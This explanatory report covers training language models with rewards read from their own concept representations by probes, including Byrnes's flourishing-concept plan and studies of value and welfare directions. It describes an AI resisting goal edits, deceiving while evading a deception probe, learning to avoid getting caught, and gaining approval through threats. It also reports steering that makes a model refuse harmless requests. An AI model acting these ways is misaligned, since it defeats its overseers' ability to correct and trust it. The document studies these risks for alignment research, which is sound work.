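# Deriving training rewards from a model's own internal concept representations

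## What it means to reward a model from its own representations

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by giving its behavior a score, called a reward, and making high-scoring behavior more common. For a language model, a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, the reward normally comes from outside the model. People compare answers, a second network imitates their choices, or a program checks whether a sum is right. Some researchers instead take the reward from inside the model. A network that has learned from a lot of text represents concepts such as truth, harm or wellbeing in the numbers it computes. A small classifier can turn those numbers into a single measure of how strongly a concept is present, which researchers then use as all or part of the reward.

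The practice is new and disputed. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used such readings to train a model to retract or correct its own false claims. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, reports that some people in AI safety call any use of a model's internals in training "the most forbidden technique". He disagrees with that attitude. He does not know whether the leading labs should train this way, but he thinks it would be a clear mistake not to find out.

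### From text to activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers from a lookup table. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for inspecting and editing networks, describe what happens to it there. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both blocks add their results to the list and overwrite nothing. Leaving out a normalization step, one layer computes:

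x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares it to a shared memory because later layers can read what earlier layers stored there. After the last layer, the network converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input, and the pattern of activations for a given input is the network's representation of that input. Activations differ from weights, which are the numbers that training sets and that stay the same from one input to the next.

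### Why learning to predict produces concepts

Nobody programs concepts such as "sarcasm" or "truth" into a language model. The first and longest stage of training only adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose a film review complains about the plot for two paragraphs and then continues "I left the cinema feeling". Whether "thrilled" or "cheated" comes next depends on the writer's opinion, which no single earlier word may state. A network whose activations track that opinion predicts the next word better, so training favors it.

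*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) starts from a table of which words follow which contexts in the training text. It shows that linguistic concepts correspond to the main directions of variation in that table, even though the table has no entries for the concepts themselves. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that learning to predict language, without contact with the physical world, yields concepts organized much as people organize them. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) tracked a network during training and found that each stage of learning corresponded to the appearance, in its activations, of the hidden variable it needed to use a longer stretch of context.

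The most exact statement comes from Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. They suppose that hidden concepts generate text, and write p(c | x) for the probability that the concepts take the values c, given the text x so far. If h is the list of activations that feeds the output layer, they prove that

h ≈ A · log p(c | x) + b

where log p(c | x) lists the log-probabilities of every combination of concept values, A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed list. Put plainly, a well-trained predictor holds a set of graded beliefs about the hidden concepts, scrambled by nothing worse than a linear map. The proof needs idealized conditions, among them a network that has learned the true distribution of next tokens and text that nearly settles which concepts produced it. Real networks meet these only roughly. Experiments on three families of language models (Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek)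 agreed with the result all the same.

A system's world model is the part that predicts its data or surroundings, and so holds its concepts. In a language model, the same weights make these predictions and generate the text. Other designs use separate parts for the two.

### Reading a concept with a probe

If beliefs about a concept sit in the activations as a linear function, a very simple device can get them out. A probe is a small classifier fitted to a network's activations to detect one concept. The standard version computes

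readout = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number (unrelated to the b above). The product w · h is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1.

This example uses activation lists with three entries, though real ones have thousands. A probe for "this statement is true" has w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.3, and a sentence produces h = (2, −1, 0.5). Then w · h = 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. Adding b gives 0.8, so the readout is sigmoid(0.8) ≈ 0.69. For a second sentence with h = (0.5, 1, 1), w · h + b = −1 + 0.3 = −0.7, and the readout is about 0.33. The probe therefore scores the first sentence as more likely to be true.

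To find w and b, researchers usually collect examples with known labels, run the network on them, and adjust the probe until its readouts match the labels. This can take few examples, because the network has already computed most of what the probe needs. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted probes to a small language model to grade answers to science questions. With 50 training questions, the probe scored 0.767 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights each class equally and has a maximum of 1. With 1,000 questions it scored 0.834, and replacing the linear probe with a small neural network added almost nothing. The choice of activations mattered more. Averaging them over the whole text, instead of taking them at the last token, cut the score to 0.761.

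The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe scores two true sentences at 0.9 and 0.69, and two false ones at 0.75 and 0.33. It scores the true sentence higher in three of the four true–false pairs, so its AUC is 0.75. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all would leave it unchanged. To treat the scores as degrees of belief, we also need the probe to be calibrated, so that about 70% of the statements it scores at 0.7 are true.

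A good score on either measure has a limited meaning. Probes became popular in the second half of the 2010s as a way to test whether a property, such as a word's grammatical category, could be recovered from a given layer, and researchers found many that could. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers must still be careful about what they conclude from such findings. A probe shows that information is present, but showing that the network uses it requires altering the activations and observing a change in behavior.

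### Rewards, policies and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing outputs: for each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. The reward is a number attached to an answer. Most current methods connect the two by a policy gradient, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, boils down to one line:

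change in weights ∝ score × (direction that makes this answer more likely)

The model writes several answers, and each gets a reward. The training program typically subtracts the average reward from each one, so better-than-average answers get positive scores and worse-than-average answers get negative scores. If two answers earn 0.9 and 0.3, their scores are +0.3 and −0.3, and the update makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. The update uses only the number, so it works the same way whether the reward comes from a person, a program or a probe.

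Whatever its source, the reward is nearly always a proxy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the standard framing, in which designers care about a true reward that they cannot compute and use a proxy that they can. In training from human feedback, the proxy is a reward model, a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. Optimizing a proxy runs into Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Machine-learning researchers call the result overoptimization. Reward and real quality rise together for a while, then quality falls as the reward keeps rising. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples. An overoptimized model does get better at earning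 the reward, even on new prompts, but the reward doesn't fully capture what the designers want. He gives the example of long, confident answers that score well but don't help anyone.

The common brake is a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. Training then maximizes

E[r] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

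where E[r] is the average reward, the reference is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training, and β sets how much each unit of drift costs. To see it at work, take a reference model that gives two answers equal odds, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.3. At β = 1 the best policy picks the higher-scoring answer about 65% of the time. At β = 0.1 it does so 99.8% of the time, and with no penalty, always. The penalty doesn't make the reward any more accurate; it limits how hard the policy can lean on it. Lambert notes that many recent recipes for training models to reason switch it off altogether. Those recipes mostly reward answers that a program can check, and a probe's readout offers no such assurance.

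### Three questions for every case

Schemes that reward a model from its own representations can look alike and behave very differently, depending on how they answer three questions.

A probe can read either a fixed copy of the network that training does not change (a frozen reader) or the network being trained (a live reader). A frozen reader processes the text the policy wrote, so the policy can change the readout only by writing something different. With a live reader, the activations can also change while the text stays the same. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a preliminary run with four models that had gone through reinforcement learning without any probe in the reward. Their activations barely differed from the originals, and the AUC of a probe fitted beforehand changed by at most 0.002. Models trained to imitate another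 model's outputs had moved much further. The paper does not treat the first result as reassuring, because models that have hardly changed cannot show whether a probe still works after a model changes.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, argues that human brains use an in-between design. He reasons that people feel good when they merely believe a faraway friend is happy, so some innate reward must respond to activity inside a learned world model. On his account, the world model keeps learning from its prediction errors, while the reward trains a separate system of desires.

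The labels used to fit a probe may come from people or from another model. Prasad and colleagues, for example, used a larger model with web search to grade claims, then fitted probes to imitate its grades. A probe may also be found without labels. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), in its review of earlier work, mentions an unsupervised method that answers yes-no questions from a model's activations alone. The source of the probe affects whose mistakes it is likely to repeat. Some teams may also refit the probe during training, which Nanda regards as more dangerous than keeping it fixed because it could produce a model that no simple probe can read.

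The probe's readout can influence the model's weights in three ways, from most to least direct. It can be part of a differentiable loss, in which case training calculates how each weight affects the probe's output and adjusts the weights to move that output. It can be a reward, in which case a policy gradient uses the number but no gradient passes through the probe. Or the probe can tag or sort examples, and an ordinary training method then learns from the tags.

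*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), a forum post in favor of such training, ranks four combinations of these answers from least to most promising: gradients through the probe, a live reader that supplies a reward, a frozen reader, and Byrnes's separated world model. The ranking is based mostly on reasoning about how training works, and only a few experiments support it so far.

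### The attraction and the worry

People can label only a limited number of examples, and only for what they notice. A network's concept of honesty or harm draws on everything the network has learned, and may be better than any set of labels people could write. It may also cover problems that don't show in the model's text. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites earlier work in which probes detected deception and subtle toxicity of this kind.

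Training might change the readout without changing the behavior. A model penalized whenever a probe detects deception might become honest, or it might keep deceiving with activations that the probe no longer detects. The second outcome is decoupling, in which the readout stops tracking its concept, though the network may still represent the concept as well as before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Byrnes quotes, expressed this concern in 2022 as "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

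## The proposal to reward an AI's concept of human flourishing

The most ambitious scheme of this kind would find an AI's own concept of human flourishing and make the AI value it. Byrnes described this plan in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), and he considers it mediocre himself. He does not know whether it would lead to a good future, meaning only one that is much better than the present. But it is roughly what he would try if somebody published the algorithm for a dangerously capable AI tomorrow. Nobody has built the type of AI the plan concerns, so the case for and against it rests on argument rather than experiments.

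### A learner with separate beliefs and values

Byrnes's proposal applies to what he calls brain-like AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do things like invent technologies and run complex projects. Brain-like AGI would learn using algorithms similar to those a human brain uses over a lifetime. Byrnes considers these algorithms a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how its world works and uses that knowledge to plan.

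In his simplified account of the brain, a world model (roughly the cortex) produces thoughts, which can be memories, plans or imagined scenes. A separate value function (roughly the basal ganglia) gives each thought a score, which he calls its valence. A thought with positive valence stays, and if it is a plan, the person will probably carry it out. A thought with negative valence is replaced by another. People also have an innate reward function, which makes pain bad and makes food good when they are hungry. A learning algorithm adjusts the value function to anticipate these rewards.

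In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* (2023), Byrnes models a thought as a bundle of concepts whose valences roughly add up:

V(thought) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Each v is the valence of one concept, and each a measures how large a part that concept plays in the thought.

To explain what this implies, he imagines that the person you admire most tells you how wonderful the moon is, and makes such an impression that you become a moon lover. The moon's valence in your value function has gone up, which affects every thought involving the moon, even though you have learned no new facts about it. If the thought of hanging a moon poster is half "moon", three-tenths "poster" and two-tenths "white circle on black", with valences of 0, 1 and 0, it scores 0.3. Raising the moon's valence to 10 brings the score to 5.3, which may be enough for you to choose hanging the poster over an evening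 out. Moon trading cards and a seat on a lunar mission also become appealing, although nobody ever rewarded you for either.

Byrnes agrees that calling the moon good or bad is odd, since the moon is neither an action nor an outcome, but he doubts that a clever person would stop loving the moon for that reason. If you keep asking why you should do something, the answers have to end in something that simply seems good to you.

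Adding up valences works badly for some thoughts, such as "a supervillain is about to blow up the moon". If someone loves the moon, the formula gives this thought a high score because the moon plays a large part in it, but that person would hate the idea. In 2023 Byrnes suggested that the brain registers the moon as first present and then absent, and that the loss counts as negative, though he had not settled the details. In June 2026 he revised his account so that the linear formula covers only the learned part of valence, which innate drives can override. He attributes many of the exceptions to those drives. This leaves an unresolved problem in the plan, because the edited AI would have almost no innate drives but would still need to dislike the end of human flourishing.

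### Editing the value function

Byrnes reasons that an AI that has learned from enough human language will have a concept of human flourishing, because it has to work out what people mean by the phrase. One commenter on the plan pointed to existing models that can predict how pleasant people find images and texts. The engineers would let the AI learn until it had the concept, find the activations that go with it, and give them a very high valence. To be safe, they could set every other valence to zero. The formula would then reduce to the strength of the flourishing concept times a constant. This is a linear probe without the sigmoid, and the AI would choose among its plans by the probe's output.

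The edit also has to persist through further learning. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes writes that the engineers could turn off the algorithm that updates values or, more realistically, alter it so that the desire for flourishing never fades and no other desire becomes as strong.

None of this strictly involves a reward, but Byrnes has also sketched a variant that does. It uses a learned model he calls a thought assessor, which takes the AI's thoughts as input and predicts one thing about them. The AI would watch many videos while people labeled them second by second, marking good examples of flourishing and moments when someone says the words "human flourishing". These labels would train the assessor, which should respond most strongly to the AI's concept of flourishing and more weakly to related concepts, such as happiness, love and wisdom. The engineers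 would then freeze the assessor and run the AI, rewarding each thought in proportion to the assessor's output.

The assessor's weights stay fixed, but the world model it reads keeps learning. Byrnes worries that the world model could drift until the assessor responds to something random, so the AI might have to return to labeled videos from time to time. He has also considered using several assessors, such as one for honesty and one for helpfulness. He would not simply add up their scores, because a plan could then offset terrible scores on most of them with an enormous score on one. Sharply diminishing returns for each assessor, or a minimum score that every plan must reach on each, would make that harder.

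"Human flourishing" is a placeholder. The plan needs a concept that forms a single unit in the world model and has plenty of concrete examples, so Byrnes decided against "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. He has no idea what that would look like in practice, and the closest things to it in his own mind are philosophical blog posts.

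### Picking out the wrong concept

If the engineers look for activations that appear when a character in a video says "human flourishing", they may find the concept of a person saying those words. An AI that valued this would have reason to fill the world with recordings of the phrase. Byrnes accepts that this could happen, so he would treat the activations only as a candidate and study when else they appear and what they connect to before making the edit. The AI must also distinguish the real world from videos, which may require some training in a robot body. That training would add to the cost, and a developer who skipped it could get ahead of competitors.

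John Wentworth had earlier given a reason for hope in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He argues that "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning a summary that keeps the information about a tree that is relevant to distant things and drops the rest, such as the position of each molecule. Such summaries are useful to a predictor with limited capacity, which would explain why many different networks develop a simple internal representation of trees. Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that networks built for prediction also develop a simple representation of human values.

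The system might then learn to use that representation during later training on human feedback, because the representation is already available and fits the feedback well. But the feedback is only a proxy for what people value. It has to be good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal how people collected it. Otherwise, the system will do better by modeling the collection process. Wentworth wasn't sure that any feedback meets both conditions. He gave this step a 10–20% chance of working if the representation exists, and the whole path about a 10% chance. In later comments, he was more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but less sure that human values themselves are one.

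Byrnes doubts that the concept people want is the simpler one to learn. He compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require a model of what the other person believes, and he expects an AI to learn the second first, because getting caught produces visible annoyance. If he is right, training on feedback would lead to the wrong concept from the first update, and stopping early wouldn't help. His own plan relies less on luck, since people inspect the concept before they install it, but it needs tools good enough to tell the two concepts apart.

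Even with the right concept, the AI might raise its score by altering itself to believe that everyone is flourishing. Byrnes thinks it would not, because it would judge any plan to alter itself by its current values, which concern actual flourishing. Similarly, someone who loves the moon wouldn't arrange to mistake a paper circle on the ceiling for the moon.

A commenter replied that this protects bad values just as well as good ones. Someone who already takes the paper circle for the moon will judge any correction by its effect on the paper circle, and reject it. Byrnes responded by distinguishing three cases: engineers install the wrong concept, an AI with the right concept acts on short-term desires it later regrets, or an AI with the right concept fails out of ignorance. His argument about self-deception doesn't help with the first case, so preventing it depends entirely on the check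 before the edit.

### Concepts about the AI itself

An obvious alternative to rewarding the concept of flourishing is to reward the concept "I am being helpful", on the condition that the AI also accepts correction. Byrnes thinks this concept would be hard to find, a difficulty he calls the first-person problem. Videos can show an AI what it looks like when Alice deceives Bob, but the AI could consistently believe that Alice shouldn't deceive Bob and that it may do so itself. To find the activations for "I am being helpful", engineers would have to observe the AI while it is being sincerely helpful. They can't tell this from its actions, because an AI with bad intentions could act the same way.

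One commenter suggested showing the AI labeled videos of itself. But the labels would record what people believed about its behavior, so they would miss any lies people did not notice. Byrnes makes the same point about labeling an AI's actions as it works, because the labels do not distinguish "said something dishonest" from "got caught saying something dishonest". He concludes that a concept about the outside world is easier to find, though better interpretability tools could change that.

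### When the concept comes apart

"Human flourishing" is a loose set of associations. They mostly go together in everyday cases, but an AI that learns a lot and can change the world will consider plans that fit some of them and not others. Byrnes accepts, for example, that the AI might stop people from becoming more than human, because "transhuman flourishing" is a poor match for the concept it values. He has also imagined it replacing humanity with an endless computer game that happens to match the concept better. In 2023 he answered this objection by saying that the plan gives people no control over how the AI resolves such cases, and that one can only hope for the best.

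By 2025 Byrnes had become more pessimistic, partly because he thinks people's intuitions mislead them here. "Flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good". When people judge whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they consult their own moral reactions and say yes if they like what they imagine. This lets them extend the concept smoothly to any situation. The AI would have learned the concept's associations but would have no such reactions to consult, so Byrnes expects it to make mistakes that people would find blatant.

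Language models are evidence against Byrnes's view, since they can give sensible answers about whether a science-fiction scenario amounts to flourishing. Byrnes replies that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so these cases are not really new to the model. The future could be as unfamiliar to a model trained on today's text as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian. A commenter disagreed, arguing that models such as Claude Opus already reason well about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, and that a lot of human morality comes from culture, which a model can learn. It is hard to see how an experiment could settle this, because a fair test would need situations that are unlike anything people have written about but where people still agree on the right answer.

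Byrnes thinks that the longer a reward function shapes an AI's values, the more closely they come to match it, errors included. He therefore sees a risk in the obvious remedy of continuing to correct the AI's values as the world changes. If human approval is part of the reward, for example, the AI may learn that threatening people's families is a good way to get approval. The one-time edit avoids this risk by giving up on later correction, but the thought assessor's reward keeps shaping the value function, so the AI can learn to exploit any quirk in the assessor.

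A more modest safeguard would detect when the AI's concepts are breaking down and treat any plan it is then considering as bad. An AI with this safeguard might never do anything, and its developers would be tempted to make it less cautious until it did. Other researchers hope to find concepts so precise that they never break down. Byrnes does not know of any that a powerful AI could also safely pursue single-mindedly and that would be useful against other, dangerous AIs.

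### Useful habits and the timing of the edit

If everything except flourishing has zero valence, the AI might neglect to recharge its battery. An all-knowing planner would still recharge, because the plan "recharge, and so be able to help people flourish later" includes the valued concept, but real systems can't work out every step from first principles. Byrnes thinks the brain deals with this by passing value backward. If keeping a to-do list repeatedly helps you get something you want, the list becomes a little appealing. He would let the AI's old valences fade gradually while this process builds up new ones.

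But then the AI values its habits as well as flourishing, and nothing in its code marks which of them is the real goal. Byrnes admits that the AI might reflect on its life and choose the habits. He is hopeful mainly because a habit picks up less value than the goal it serves, so the AI should still value flourishing much more. He adds that the desire for flourishing doesn't have to prevail completely, as long as the other desires don't overwhelm it.

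The engineers must also time the edit carefully, after the AI understands flourishing but before it is able or willing to stop them. Byrnes expects most capable AIs to resist changes to their goals by default. A person in the middle of a long campaign to prevent nuclear war would turn down a drug that made them content with the world as it is, and an AI with plans for the distant future would refuse the edit for the same reason. Byrnes hopes the AI will understand flourishing well before it starts to resist. He suggests widening the gap by keeping the AI isolated and by beginning with a stage in which it only learns to predict and takes no actions.

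### The argument from compassion

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, February 2026) answers Yudkowsky's objection with the example of human compassion. Byrnes thinks compassion rests on a reward that responds to beliefs, and he argues that people do not simply learn to defeat that reward.

*Reward Function Design* (2025) uses a simpler case, fear of spiders, to explain why evolution might have produced a reward of this kind. Genes can build a detector for a big spider in view, but not for one hidden somewhere in the room. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, you could feel better by closing your eyes, and you would soon learn to treat unseen spiders as harmless. Byrnes therefore proposes that the brain has learned predictors that read the world model and trigger the reward themselves. His thought assessors are modeled on these predictors.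 For compassion, he believes the predictor learns only while another person is physically present. The rest of the time its learning rate is zero, but it still responds to thoughts about people. That would explain why most people don't gradually stop caring about friends who are away. In machine-learning terms, the predictor is a probe that is updated only when reliable labels are available.

The next step in the argument depends on separating beliefs from desires, so that the reward changes only the value function. If the thought of a friend in pain brings a negative reward, you come to dislike plans that would hurt the friend. But Byrnes argues that your world model doesn't learn to represent the pain in some other form that the predictor would miss, because that wouldn't improve the world model's predictions.

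Byrnes corrected this on February 13, about a week after publishing it. In an example with illustrative numbers, an AI has a probe that penalizes deception and three plans already in its world model. An honest plan earns a reward of 0.6. Plan A is deceptive and would earn 1, but it triggers the probe and loses the entire reward. Plan B is also deceptive, but the probe misses it, so it earns the full 1. The reward doesn't create plan B, but if the AI tries it, a policy gradient will make it more common. Plans that only partly escape the probe may also earn a little extra, and training could move through them step by step toward B. Byrnes still considers his proposal much less hopeless than the same scheme in a language model, because the reward cannot directly reshape the beliefs that the probe reads.

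Desires can also affect beliefs indirectly. In *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs* (2023), Byrnes notes that you can't make yourself believe your wallet is full of cash, since opening it would prove you wrong, but you can choose what to look at. Someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can search for news about violent socialists, read the top 50 stories, and come to believe it through ordinary learning from evidence. Similarly, a person who finds a friend's illness painful to think about may stop asking how the friend is. Byrnes thinks that such effects make human compassion less reliable than it looks in theory, and he doesn't offer the brain's design as a complete solution.

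### Language models and gradient routing

Language models lack the separation that the argument requires, so a reward that changes a model's behavior can also change the activations a probe reads. Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky that the straightforward version of the proposal is almost certainly a bad idea for these models. He would make an exception if interpretability tools could catch every harmful thought, but he considers that unlikely.

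*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) points out that a policy gradient puts no direct pressure on a language model to disguise its activations either. It can still favor text that the probe misses, much as it favors plan B in Byrnes's correction. The remaining difference is that each update to a language model also changes the weights that produce its representations, so the representations can shift as a side effect, even without pressure to evade the probe.

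A commenter on the February post suggested gradient routing, which restricts chosen training updates to chosen parts of a network. Updates from a probe's reward would change only the parameters responsible for desires, not those responsible for beliefs. The commenter did not know whether a language model has such parameters, or whether developers could create them without making the model less capable. Developers might have to build in the division from the start of training, or they might be able to find it afterward with interpretability tools. Even then, training on the reward might undermine the probe indirectly. The division would be harder to find if Wentworth is right that beliefs and desires in advanced AI will form inside a single learned structure, with no boundary built by engineers.

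## Value concepts found inside language models

Byrnes's plan assumes that an AI trained on human language will have a concept of human flourishing that engineers can find. Researchers can partly check this in current language models by searching the models' activations for representations of wellbeing, moral goodness and other values.

Such studies can support three claims. The first is that a probe can decode a concept from the model's activations. The second is that the concept affects behavior, which researchers usually test by steering, or adding a direction to the activations and observing how the model's behavior changes. The third is that the model's concept matches what people mean by the word, even in unfamiliar cases. A reward depends most on this match, because training favors whatever outputs score highest, and those may look nothing like the examples used to fit the probe. There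 is now good evidence that concepts can be decoded and that they affect behavior, but very little that they match what people mean in unfamiliar cases.

### Wellbeing in text embeddings

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) was an early test from the research organization FAR AI. It studied embeddings, the lists of numbers a model produces to summarize a text. The test used about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, and each pair came with a human judgment of which scenario was more pleasant. In one pair, someone buys a toothbrush whose bristles either feel soft or hurt their gums.

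The best results came from putting both scenarios, S and T, in one prompt, for example by stating that S is more pleasant than T. The team subtracted the embedding of the same prompt with S and T swapped from the embedding of the original. They then used principal component analysis, which needs no labels, to find the direction along which these differences varied most. They used labels only in the final step, a logistic fit that determined which end of the direction meant "more pleasant".

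With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, this single direction ranked 73.7% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT-large, an older language model trained on all the labeled examples, got 74.6%. Embedding each scenario separately gave 68.4% at best.

This shows that a rough measure of pleasantness can be decoded with very little help from labels, though the prompts also gave some help because several mentioned pleasantness. The study did not test effects on behavior, and its test scenarios were of the same kind as its training scenarios. Pleasantness, as judged by a typical American, is also a much narrower concept than flourishing.

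### From abstract values to decisions

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe trained on abstract descriptions of a value can also detect that value in stories and decisions. They used six open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and ten values, including equality, curiosity, courage, patriotism and rest. For each value, they collected 800 short passages, half of them about the value, and had GPT-4o score every word's relevance to it from 0 to 6. They trained a linear probe at each layer on 90% of the passages and kept the probe that did best on the remaining 10%.

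The curiosity probe should respond to a story about children who spend hours deciphering an old diary, even if the word "curiosity" never appears. In all six models, each value's probe generally scored stories about that value higher than stories about other values. The probes also generally scored the reasoning behind decisions higher when it reflected the matching value.

The team then steered the models with the probes' weights. Strengthening a value made a model more likely to detect it in a story and to choose the option consistent with it. Steering did not change how the models judged abstract descriptions, and the team suggests that abstract values may act as stable anchors. But the comparison was uneven, because the team had removed stories on which a model was already nearly certain, while most of the abstract passages were clear-cut and left little room for change.

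*BACH-V* therefore provides evidence that value concepts can be decoded from a model and that they affect its behavior. It provides little evidence that these concepts match what humans mean, because language models wrote many of the texts, scored the words and checked the probes. The probes also measure whether a text is about a value, not whether it upholds the value, so a reward based on the equality probe might favor a speech against equality. Byrnes has a similar worry about an AI that values recordings of the words "human flourishing".

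### Whether things are going well

In reinforcement learning, "value" means the reward a system can expect from its current situation onward. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for an equivalent in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 in reply. Using the first paragraph written after the player had discovered the rule, they averaged the model's activations after the point where the text satisfied the rule and subtracted the average from before that point. The resulting direction distinguished the two parts of the paragraph with an AUC above 0.95, even for 25 held-out rules.

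The same direction tracked the model's confidence in other tasks. The team asked the model whether its answers to 455 competition mathematics questions were correct. The readout just before each reply separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUC above 0.75. Steering toward high value made the model backtrack less and write code with fewer comments, while steering toward low value made it backtrack more.

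Training also changed the readouts. The team trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, using direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred word had the highest readout among the options in 21% of trials before training, close to chance, and in 36.2% afterward. Training on something can therefore make the model represent it as success, which matters for anyone who wants to use the axis as a reward with a live reader.

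In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) found a related direction by training models in a maze. They wanted a reward without emotional associations, so they marked the tiles with emoji of office supplies. Ruler tiles gave a reward, rolodex tiles gave a punishment, and receipt tiles were close to neutral. After training, they averaged the activations for routes that ended on a ruler and subtracted the average for all other routes, then did the same for the rolodex.

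The two directions were nearly opposite. *functional-wellbeing*, a replication by davidafrica, gives the original cosine as −0.85, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Some of this opposition comes from how the directions are calculated. If the averages for the three tiles were equally long and at right angles to each other, subtracting the other two from each would already give −0.5. The replication's figure of −0.54 for Qwen3-4B is therefore weak evidence, but its −0.86 for Qwen3-14B is much stronger. In Llama-3.1-8B, which did not master the maze, the cosine was +0.09. Han also reports that the directions remain opposed when compared using only the neutral routes, which avoids the effect of the subtraction.

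Outside the maze, the axis tracked whether answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions were right, even among answers with similar confidence. Steering models toward the punishment end made them more negative, less confident and more likely to refuse harmless requests. Steering had the same effects on models that had never been in the maze, so Han and colleagues conclude that training used an existing direction. According to the conference abstract, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, the effects also largely persist when supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, replaces reinforcement learning.

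They call this direction a "functional welfare" axis, meaning that it represents how well things are going for the system's own goals, and they make no claim about experience. Both this axis and the value axis can be decoded and affect behavior, but neither represents human wellbeing. Rewarding them could also backfire. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* points out that the welfare axis combines tracking success with unhelpful reactions to failure. Pushing activations toward the good end might therefore leave a model less able to notice when it is failing.

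### The latent value hypothesis

In training on AI feedback, a model compares answers using written principles, called a constitution, and then learns from its own judgments. This can make the model safer even though it receives no new information. Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, proposes the latent value hypothesis as a possible explanation. It holds that training on internet text gives a model directions that represent human values, but the model makes little use of them when it writes. Under this hypothesis, a constitution activates these directions, and training on the judgments connects them to the model's output.

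Young's mathematical version makes three assumptions. Here h is the model's representation of an answer:

true safety = h · v* + noise

log-probability of writing the answer = h · w + constant

probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 = sigmoid((h₁ − h₂) · v_c)

The direction v* represents true safety, w represents what the model tends to write, and v_c is the direction the constitution activates. Training on the verdicts with a KL penalty of strength β changes w to w + v_c/β. If representations vary equally in all directions, a small step of this kind improves safety exactly when v_c · v* is positive.

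In Young's two-dimensional example, the safety direction is v* = (1, 0), the model's writing direction is w = (0.1, 0.995), and its judgment direction under the constitution is v_c = (0.95, 0.31). The model's writing therefore has little to do with safety, but its judgments are closely related to it. Adding v_c to w with weight β = 1 gives a new writing direction of (1.05, 1.305). Rescaled to length 1, this has a safety component of 0.63, up from 0.1. A bad constitution with v_c = (−0.8, 0.6) would instead lower the safety component to −0.40, making the model prefer unsafe answers. Young suggests that even a well-meant constitution that tells a model not to be preachy could point away from safety.

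Even a perfect constitution is limited by how much of true safety the representation captures. Let ρ be the correlation between true safety and the captured part. Assuming normally distributed noise, a perfect constitution falls short of perfect knowledge by (1 − ρ)/√π standard deviations of safety when choosing between two answers, or about 0.11 for ρ = 0.8.

The hypothesis fits earlier findings, such as a direction for refusing harmful requests that exists in models before any safety training. But Young reports no new experiments, and the first assumption presupposes that a direction for true safety exists. That assumption also doesn't work for qualities such as assertiveness, where both too much and too little are bad. Young expects self-judgment to fail on new moral dilemmas and on norms that are rare in the training text, and a probe's readout would probably fail on them too.

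### Emotional tone

A probe for wellbeing or goodness may have found emotional tone instead, meaning whether a text sounds happy or unhappy. This could explain the toothbrush example, because soft bristles sound nicer than sore gums. Models do have a direction for emotional tone. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, found that changing good news to bad news on the same topic reversed the models' internal response, and that steering with the good-news direction made neutral prompts more positive.

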